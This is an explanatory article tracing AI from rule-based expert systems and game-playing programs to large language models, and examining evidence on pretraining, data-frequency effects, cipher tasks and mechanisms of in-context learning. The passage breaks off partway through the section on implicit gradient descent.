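# Why large language models are general: task-agnostic training, in-context learning and scaling

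## What kept earlier AI systems to one task, and what is said to be different now?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The same model, with the same internal numbers, writes computer code, solves mathematics problems, translates, and answers questions about law or cooking. For most of the time since the 1950s, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that did one thing well did only that thing. Making it do something else meant rebuilding much of it, though how much and which part depended on the kind of system.

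### Expert systems

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on handwritten rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the builders of MYCIN, one of the best-known examples, describes two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules about a subject, and the inference engine is the general machinery that chains the rules together. Given "if A then B" and "if B then C", the engine can work backwards from whether C holds to whether A does, and then ask the user about A. To fill the knowledge base, engineers worked with a human expert to turn what the expert knew into rules, a process called knowledge engineering.

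A group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised doctors on which drugs to give for serious infections. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical rule: if an organism's identity is uncertain, and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. MYCIN had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

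MYCIN performed well within its field. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases, with one of each ten coming from MYCIN. Eight outside specialists graded the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. Yu and colleagues conceded that ten cases is a small sample, but poor performance was clearly not the reason MYCIN was limited to infections.

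The inference engine did not restrict MYCIN to medicine either. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how Bill van Melle, starting in 1974, tried replacing the system's medical knowledge with knowledge of another subject. He chose the horn circuit of a car, wrote fifteen rules from a 1975 Pontiac service manual, and found that the engine could handle them. The Stanford group later packaged the engine without the medical knowledge as EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN".

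Filling EMYCIN with rules for a new subject took a lot of work. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore recorded how long it took for two systems. SACON, which advised engineers on how to analyse structures such as aircraft wings, took about four hours for each of its first 170 rules. CLOT, which covered bleeding disorders, took about one hour a rule, but its knowledge came from a third-year medical student and no specialist had yet refined it. Bennett and Engelmore called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that a rule-based system also had to leave out any expertise the doctors could not put into words.

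Rule-based systems were also hard to maintain. XCON, which John McDermott and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), checked customers' orders for DEC's computers, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinet. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98% and savings of about $25 million a year. But DEC kept changing its products, and the rules had to be updated each time. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, reports about 750 rules at delivery in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, with about half of them, or roughly 3,000, changing every year. The system was becoming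 steadily harder to alter, and Wright (1993) describes the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent as the most serious drawback of the whole approach.

A second system needed its own maintainers, even for a closely related job. When DEC took on XSEL, which helped sales staff put together the orders that XCON then checked, XCON's maintainers had no time to work on it, so the company had to train other people. According to Polit, DEC eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to have enough staff to maintain such programs.

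The commercial boom in expert systems barely outlasted the decade. Forecasters had put the market at $4 billion, but Gill (1995), in *EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS*, reported that it turned out to be about a tenth of that. Some of the selling had relied on simple demonstrations. One vendor's standard demonstration was a wine adviser with about 40 rules, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection from the industry. Gill also followed up early commercial systems and found that most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

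Gill found that many of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals. The causes he identified for their abandonment were mostly managerial: users did not accept the system, priorities shifted, developers left, or the company struggled to move from development to maintenance. The last two are related to the systems' narrowness. A program that relies on thousands of hand-written rules needs people who understand those rules for as long as it runs, and the money spent employing them buys help with only one task. Upkeep therefore contributed to the end of the boom, though Gill's evidence does not establish that it was the main cause, let alone the only one.

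### Game players

Programs for chess and Go gradually stopped relying on human experts. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still relied on them heavily. Its special-purpose chips examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them by thousands of features, such as the safety of the king, which IBM's engineers had designed and tuned with help from grandmasters. Searching ahead through possible moves would have worked for other board games, but the chips, the scoring and the library of openings were only for chess. IBM would have had to replace all three to play Go, and nobody knew how to write down a good way of scoring a Go position.

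AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, learned the scoring instead. It used neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from recorded games. It then had the program play against versions of itself and adjusted the weights to favour moves that led to wins. This second step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used one algorithm to reach a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from the rules alone and without human games.

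AlphaZero was a general algorithm, but it produced a separate player for each game. DeepMind gave each game its own encoding of the board and moves and trained a new network from random weights, so the network that played chess could not play Go. The method also depends on an exact simulator, in which the program can play millions of games, and on a clear result at the end of each game. Chess meets both requirements, but tasks such as treating a patient or drafting a contract meet neither.

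### Supervised classifiers

Most of the machine learning that businesses used in the 2010s was more routine. People collected examples, labelled each one with the right answer, and trained a network until its outputs matched the labels. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought neural networks back to the centre of the field in 2012, learned this way from about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Its last layer had 1,000 outputs, one for each category, so given a chest X-ray, it would still have returned one of those categories.

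A new task required new categories, new labelled examples, a new output layer and another round of training. Fine-tuning could greatly reduce the labelling. Engineers took an already trained network, kept most of its layers, and trained it further on a smaller set of new labels, but each task still ended up with its own model. Language software worked the same way, with one system for translation and another for telling whether a film review was favourable. Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, describes the past decades of machine learning as learning the relationship between inputs and outputs. People had to supply example pairs for each new relationship.

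### What a language model is

One of Wei's example sentences, "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen", shows how a language model works. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may be split into several. Suppose, for simplicity, that "Copenhagen" is a single token. Given "The capital of Denmark is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens or more. It calculates these probabilities by multiplying and adding, using its weights (also called parameters). Large models have hundreds of billions of weights.

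At the start of training the weights are random, so "Copenhagen" is no more probable than "spoon". Training compares the model's prediction with the word that actually comes next. The error is called the loss, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "Copenhagen" had a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Repeating this over a very large body of text is called pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train or run a model is called compute.

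A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may not answer a question. If the prompt, or input text, is "What is the capital of Denmark?", the model might well continue with another quiz question, since quizzes on the web come in lists. Post-training addresses this problem. Raschka explains a standard recipe in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. People write good responses to a sample of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on those responses. Annotators then rank several of the model's own responses to the same prompt. The developers use these rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the human ranking, because a program can verify the final answer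 or run the code. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

After training, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The model uses the same weights to answer a question about Denmark and a question about tax law, and only the prompt differs. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A very simple benchmark would be 500 questions about capital cities, scored by the share of correct answers.

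### The claim

People who expect language models to go further than expert systems or game-playing programs usually cite three properties. The first is task-agnostic learning, which means training on an objective that isn't specific to the tasks the model will later do. In pretraining, the model learns only to predict the next token, but Wei argues that on a large enough body of text this amounts to "massively multi-task learning", because completing the Denmark sentence requires knowledge of the world and completing others requires arithmetic or translation. The second is in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 made widely known in 2020. A user can put instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model carries out the task with its weights unchanged. The third is scaling. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, and researchers summarise the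 pattern in fitted formulas called scaling laws.

If the claim is right, these properties remove much of what limited the older systems. MYCIN's engine and AlphaZero's algorithm could both be reused for a new task, but the parts that held their competence, MYCIN's rules and AlphaZero's trained network, could not. A language model's competence is supposed to carry over to a new task because the model uses the same weights. A language model is also supposed to get better with size, whereas XCON became harder to manage as it grew. This fits AI researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking by hand.

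The claim has two parts: that the three properties make current models general, and that the present wave of AI may therefore reach further than earlier ones. The first part could be true without the second, for instance if models stayed general but stopped improving. Reaching further means covering more kinds of work, at a higher level, and continuing to improve without a new design for each task. MYCIN would not qualify, however well it handled meningitis, because its range was too narrow. Neither would a program that did everything at a beginner's level, or one that improved only when engineers rebuilt it for each field.

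Some of the field's leading figures reject the prediction, at least if it relies on scaling alone. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop producing improvements, but it quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that the age of scaling has given way to another age of research. Much of the sceptics' case concerns how people learn. A language model that has read every book about driving still cannot drive a car, whereas a teenager in Florida can pass a driving test after fifty hours of supervised driving.

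## How can predicting text teach tasks that nobody specified?

During pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights to reduce one number, the average loss over the training text. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. The formula contains no term for translation, arithmetic or any other task.

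Take the sentence "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen" again, count each word as one token, and assume that a partly trained model gives these probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Assumed probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| The capital | of | 50% | 0.7 |
| The capital of | Denmark | 1% | 4.6 |
| The capital of Denmark | is | 25% | 1.4 |
| The capital of Denmark is | Copenhagen | 50% | 0.7 |

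The five losses add up to 14.3, so the average is 2.86. Researchers often convert this to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Here it is about 17, meaning that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 17 equally likely tokens. A model that gave "Copenhagen" a probability of only 1% would have an average loss of 3.64 and a perplexity of 38. To lower the perplexity from 38 to 17, training has to make "Copenhagen" more probable after "Denmark is" but not after "France is", which in effect requires the weights to store the fact.

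### What a single prediction can require

Wei lists other sentences whose last word depends on different kinds of knowledge. After "In my free time, I like to", grammar is enough to prefer "run" to "banana". In a list of animals seen at the zoo, after giraffes and lions, "zebras" should be more likely than "spoons", which takes some sense of what words mean. If someone was laughing the entire time, the movie was probably "good" rather than "bad", and predicting that word is the same task as classifying a film review. To continue "3 + 8 + 4 =" with 15 instead of 11, the model has to add.

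Wei admits that these examples are idealised. He also goes word by word through an ordinary sentence about the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. There the model has to predict a date, then a comma, then "that", and then "relies", which may be impossible. The idealised examples show only that a skill would help predict the next word. A model without the skill could still get the film review right because "laughing" and "good" tend to occur together, and it could have memorised a common sum.

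Because the formula averages the loss over the training text, each kind of task counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Almost every sentence requires grammar, but few involve arithmetic, so a model can reach a fairly low loss and still be bad at arithmetic.

### From one model per task to one model

OpenAI's first GPT, released in 2018, used pretraining as preparation for ordinary supervised learning. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe training a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuning it on labelled examples for each of twelve tasks. Each task required a new output layer but few other changes to the design. To judge whether one sentence followed from another, the model received both as a single string with a dollar sign between them. GPT set new records on nine of the twelve tasks.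 It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with a previous best of 77.6%.

Google's BERT followed later that year. It was trained to fill in hidden words in a passage using the text on both sides, which is better suited to analysing text than to writing it. BERT also set several records, but like GPT, it still had to be fine-tuned separately for each task.

GPT-2, in 2019, dropped the fine-tuning. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and its training data came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain why they thought this might work in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system needs p(output | input, task), and the task can be part of the text. For example, an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence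 and its French translation can form one sequence of tokens. Predicting the French tokens is then both next-token prediction and the supervised translation task, so a model that predicted such sequences as well as possible would translate as well as possible. Real training stops well short of that, and in preliminary experiments the team found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than under explicit supervision.

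The web does contain demonstrations, though nobody put them there for training. Radford and colleagues found examples such as a man remarking that the word "perfume" is somewhat better in French, as "parfum". Their results, together with the human scores that OpenAI published in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), were very uneven:

| Test | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | Previous record 63.7%, humans above 92% |
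| Predicting the last word of a passage | 63.2% | Previous record 59.2%, humans above 95% |
| Answering questions about a passage (word overlap) | 55 | Humans 89 |
| Summarising news (word overlap) | 21.4 | Best trained system 32.8, three random sentences 21.0 |
| Translating French to English (word overlap) | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations 33.5 |
| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | Systems that search documents 30–50% |

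GPT-2 did best on tests that resemble next-word prediction. On questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. But it often seemed to rely on crude rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than those produced by replacing each word using a dictionary. Radford and colleagues conceded that performance without task-specific training was still far from usable.

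Some of the weak results are still good evidence for the idea. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after the article, an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that people put before a short version. When they left it out, the summarising score fell by 6.4 points. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to treat those letters as a command. The French results are also surprising, because the team had tried to remove all non-English pages and afterwards found only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than similar projects had used. (For translation, the prompt also contained a few example pairs, a technique that GPT-3 later made famous.)

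Copying from the training data explains little of GPT-2's performance. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in common language-modelling tests also appeared in that data. Excluding every overlapping example from the test of predicting a passage's last word reduced accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Users still had to find tricks like "TL;DR:", because a pretrained model only continues text. Instruction tuning, which arrived in 2021 and 2022, made these abilities much easier to use. For FLAN, a Google team that included Wei rewrote the examples in more than 60 existing language data sets as plain English instructions and fine-tuned a large pretrained model on them. The team kept whole types of task out of the training for testing. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on most of the test data sets when neither model had examples in its prompt. T0, from the BigScience research collaboration,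 got similar results with a far smaller model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human-written responses and human rankings, as described in the previous section. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

GPT-3 probably had abilities that a plain request often failed to bring out, since the small InstructGPT is unlikely to have known more than GPT-3. But instruction tuning does specify tasks, dozens of them in FLAN's case, so the models people use are not task-agnostic from start to finish. FLAN's success on types of task held out of its tuning therefore matters more to the argument than its overall scores.

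### Evidence that models learn more than wording

A model that answers a maths question might have memorised the answer or learned how to work it out. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can easily search trillions of tokens of training text for every form the answer might take. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents had made a model's answer more likely. Measuring a document's effect exactly would mean removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two models, which would take far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, a mathematical method for estimating the result of that retraining.

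They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. They then scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by how much each one influenced the model's answers. The maths questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

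For factual questions, each answer depended mostly on its own set of documents, which often contained the answer. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For maths questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced other slope questions in a similar way, even when the numbers differed. Many of these documents explained the method. One contained JavaScript code that calculates the line through two points. For the larger model, which has 35 billion parameters, documents giving the slope procedure in code or mathematics ranked among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions.

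This is fairly strong evidence that the models had learned a procedure, but weaker evidence for a general ability to reason, because influence mostly did not carry over from one type of maths question to another. The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data, so the method would miss a model's reliance on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think such reliance is unlikely, partly because the sample contained the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and the documents with those answers did not rank highly. They also left out the fine-tuning data, because earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has.

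Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, tested whether pretraining on text helps with tasks that have little to do with language. They chose 19 such tasks, including finding the median of a list of numbers and recognising a palindrome. They trained both pretrained models and networks of the same design with random starting weights on up to 10,000 labelled examples of each task. The pretrained models did better on most tasks and usually needed fewer examples. The random networks completely failed to learn the palindrome and anagram tasks, but when examples were scarce they were sometimes ahead on a few easy tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list. Neither kind learned to subtract and divide well.

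The choice of training text seemed to matter surprisingly little. Pretraining on Chinese or on computer code helped, and so did pretraining on English words strung together at random, even when rare words came up as often as common ones. A model called DeBERTa averaged 87% on six of the tasks after pretraining on random strings that kept normal word frequencies, compared with 78% without pretraining. The benefit disappeared only when the words were made up from random three-letter combinations. The paper's figures for BERT may be unreliable, because several quite different training texts have identical scores in every row, which looks like a copying error. Random strings of words contain no facts or worked sums, so this benefit can't have come from the multitask learning that Wei describes. Madasu and Srivastava point instead to the regular ways in which words are built from smaller parts.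 The study supports the view that pretraining teaches more than language. But its models were small and still needed labelled examples, so it is poor evidence that a model will do an unfamiliar task on request.

### Dependence on the training data

Although the training objective doesn't specify any tasks, the training text still determines which tasks the model practises and how often. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-2 wrote reasonable passages about half the time on topics that were common in its training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

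Multiplication makes it easy to measure how a number's frequency in the training data affects accuracy, since 23 × 18 calls for the same method as 24 × 18. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and counted how often each number appeared in its public training data. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. It was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. On addition problems, the model averaged 88.2% and the gap between the most and least frequent tenths was 16.8 points. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times in the training data, and adding more worked examples to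 the prompt did not remove the gap.

Part of the gap may come from difficulty, because numbers like 2 and 10 are both common and easy to multiply by. But Razeghi and colleagues also found large gaps when they asked the model to convert units of time, where the multiplier stays the same. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end. After eight examples, the model did this almost perfectly, and frequency hardly mattered. These results are compatible with those of Ruis and colleagues, because a model can learn a method and still apply it less reliably to unfamiliar material, particularly when the method is hard.

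*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested how next-word prediction shapes a model. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. If this training shaped a model, the researchers reasoned, the model should do better when the task is common and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

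The averages showed the same pattern. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected errors, so these scores don't reflect GPT-4's usual accuracy. The gaps are still informative because the procedure was the same for probable and improbable answers. They also show that GPT-4's post-training had not removed the effect.

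*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. It did far better than earlier models on the rare versions of tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, almost as well as from the first letter. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. A gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the problems got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order.

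Two studies from 2025 found further progress and some of the same weaknesses. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o, especially on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. But o4-mini still did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, so reasoning training isn't the only thing that helps. On two of the harder ciphers in *CipherBank*, every model tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often made mistakes decrypting names, which are hard to guess from the surrounding text.

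*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) removed all help from context by using random nonsense words. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often treated its decoded text as suspect because it wasn't real English, and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 could decode the nonsense but had trouble producing it. In five attempts to encode one phrase as "udnler coptzh", it got a letter or two wrong every time, even though its intermediate steps were correct.

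None of these models is newer than the first half of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. McCoy and colleagues also suggested a simple way around this particular problem, which is to let the model run code. A few lines of Python will decode a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13. But this works only when a person or the model can write the method as a program, which isn't possible for much of the work that people want from language models.

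## How does a model learn a task from its prompt?

GPT-2's summaries after "TL;DR:" were an early and weak case of in-context learning, in which the prompt alone sets the task. An invented task makes it easier to see what is involved. Suppose a shop sorts customers' messages with two arbitrary labels, "blue" for late deliveries and "green" for broken goods. Pretraining gives a model no reason to link those colours with those complaints. The shop writes this prompt:

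```
My parcel is a week late -> blue
The handle snapped off -> green
The courier never came -> blue
The screen arrived cracked ->
```

A capable model continues with "green".

To get the same result by fine-tuning, the shop's staff would first label messages, typically thousands of them. Training on those messages would then adjust the weights, producing a copy of the model that could label messages with no examples in the prompt. Adding a third label would take new examples and more training.

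None of this happens with the prompt above. The model processes the three examples and the new message together and computes a probability for the next token. The examples affect the answer only through the intermediate numbers in that computation. The next request starts from the same weights, so the shop has to send the examples again every time. To add a third label, it can type another line or two.

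### GPT-3

The first convincing demonstration was OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models of the same basic design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 was the largest, with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Without any fine-tuning, the team tested each model with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit (few-shot). The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 examples.

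| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (word overlap) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9, best earlier system trained without paired translations |
| English to Romanian (word overlap) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 35.2, same kind of system |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5%, best fine-tuned model that could not search documents |
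| Natural Questions, factual questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6%, same kind of model |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% | None |

A single example raised GPT-3's French-to-English translation score by more than 12 points. One sentence pair can hardly teach a model French, so the example probably made the request clearer. Translation from English to Romanian was much weaker. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the tokenizer, which OpenAI had built for GPT-2's almost entirely English data. GPT-3's training text was also mostly English (93%).

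Given examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit problems and about 10% on five-digit ones, and was 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one.

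Larger models gained more from examples. In one test, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. Presenting this as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points over zero-shot but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot performance rose faster with size than zero-shot performance did, though Brown and colleagues caution that this average is not a rigorous measure. Part of the reason may be that examples do little to help a model that can't do the task at all. Even the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit additions right.

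Fine-tuning remained useful after GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned version of Google's BERT (69.0) but far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never read a word spelled backwards. A software bug had also left some test questions in the training data. Brown and colleagues estimated that this made little difference on most tests, and they marked or withheld the results that looked doubtful.

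The results showed that in-context learning worked across many tasks, but not how the network did it. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, four of them especially influential.

### Induction heads

The first explanation relies on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer contains many attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that it gives to position j is

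weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

This formula, called the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. The query determines what the head matches on, the key determines which tokens match, and the value is the information the head copies. Each layer also has a feedforward block, which processes each position separately.

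An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, a prompt might contain the words "Velkan Moss arrived late, and nobody recognised Velkan", with each word counted as one token. In an early layer, another head copies the identity of the previous token into the vector at each position, so the vector at "Moss" includes a record that "Velkan" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Velkan" matches this record. The head therefore gives most of its weight to "Moss" and copies it, which makes "Moss" more probable as the next word. This can work even if the name never appeared in the training data.

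If a token has been followed by different tokens, the head averages over them. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the letter A has been followed by B twice and by C once, so the head predicts B with a probability of two thirds. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports this kind of head in small two-layer transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one.

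Most of the early evidence came from Anthropic, where Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* in 2022. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models, which can't build the two-step mechanism, showed no such jump. Removing the heads from small models also removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, however, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. The measure was also broader than learning a task from examples, because any useful context makes later tokens easier to predict.

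Gibson and colleagues offer an explanation for the sudden jump. One head copies the previous token and another matches on what it copied, and each is almost useless without the other. In their networks, slight regularities in the data slowly strengthened both heads. Once the two were strong enough to work together, the loss dropped sharply.

Literal copying would fail on the shop's prompt. The last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows were followed by "blue" twice and "green" once, so a plain induction head would favour "blue", which is wrong. To answer "green", the model has to match the message about the cracked screen to the one about the broken handle, even though they share no informative word.

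### Bayesian inference

A second account treats the prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, traces it to Xie and colleagues (2022), who modelled in-context learning as inference about a hidden task. Pretraining gives a model practice at something similar. To predict the next word of a document, it helps to work out from the opening lines whether the document is a recipe, a court judgment or a list of translations. In symbols, with x as the new input and y as a possible answer,

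p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | x, task) × p(task | prompt)

The sum includes a prediction for each task the model can represent, weighted by that task's probability given the prompt.

For the shop, suppose there are only two candidate tasks. In the first, "blue" means a polite message and "green" an angry one. In the second, "blue" means a late delivery and "green" means broken goods. Suppose the first task is nine times as probable as the second before any examples, and each example is ten times as likely under the second. After two examples, the odds move from 9 to 1 in favour of the first task to 100 to 9 in favour of the second, so the second now has a probability of 100/109, or about 0.92. Suppose also that the message about the cracked screen would be labelled "green" with a probability of 0.2 under the first task and 0.9 under the second.

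| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the second task | Probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Two examples are enough to reverse a strong initial assumption, which would explain why a few lines of prompt can have such a large effect. The weights don't have to change, because they already contain both tasks and the examples only change how much each one influences the output.

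In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) derive how quickly the error should fall as a prompt gets longer. They suppose that a task has K unknown parameters and that the language model uses the values that make the examples most probable, instead of averaging over tasks as in the sum above. For large numbers of examples n, the expected error falls in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of examples halves it. For one common family of distributions, the error is about K/(2n) when the examples are informative about the same parameters that matter for the new input. Badly matched examples can make it larger. Liu and colleagues assume that a language model makes this kind of estimate, so their derivation can't establish that real models do.

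### Implicit gradient descent

The third account holds that the model's computation imitates a step of gradient descent, the ordinary training method, which moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces the loss. According to this account, a transformer can compute the result of such a step for a small model implied by the prompt, while its own weights stay fixed.

Take two examples with numbers instead of words. The input (1, 0) has the label 2, and the input (0, 1) has the label 3. What should the label for (1, 1) be? A simple linear model predicts w · x, where w is a pair of weights that both start at zero. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

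½(w · (1, 0) − 2)² + ½(w · (0, 1) − 3)²

At w = (0, 0), the gradient is −2 × (1, 0) − 3 × (0, 1), or (−2, −3). A step of size 1 against the gradient moves the weights to (2, 3). The prediction for (1, 1) is then 2 + 3 = 5.

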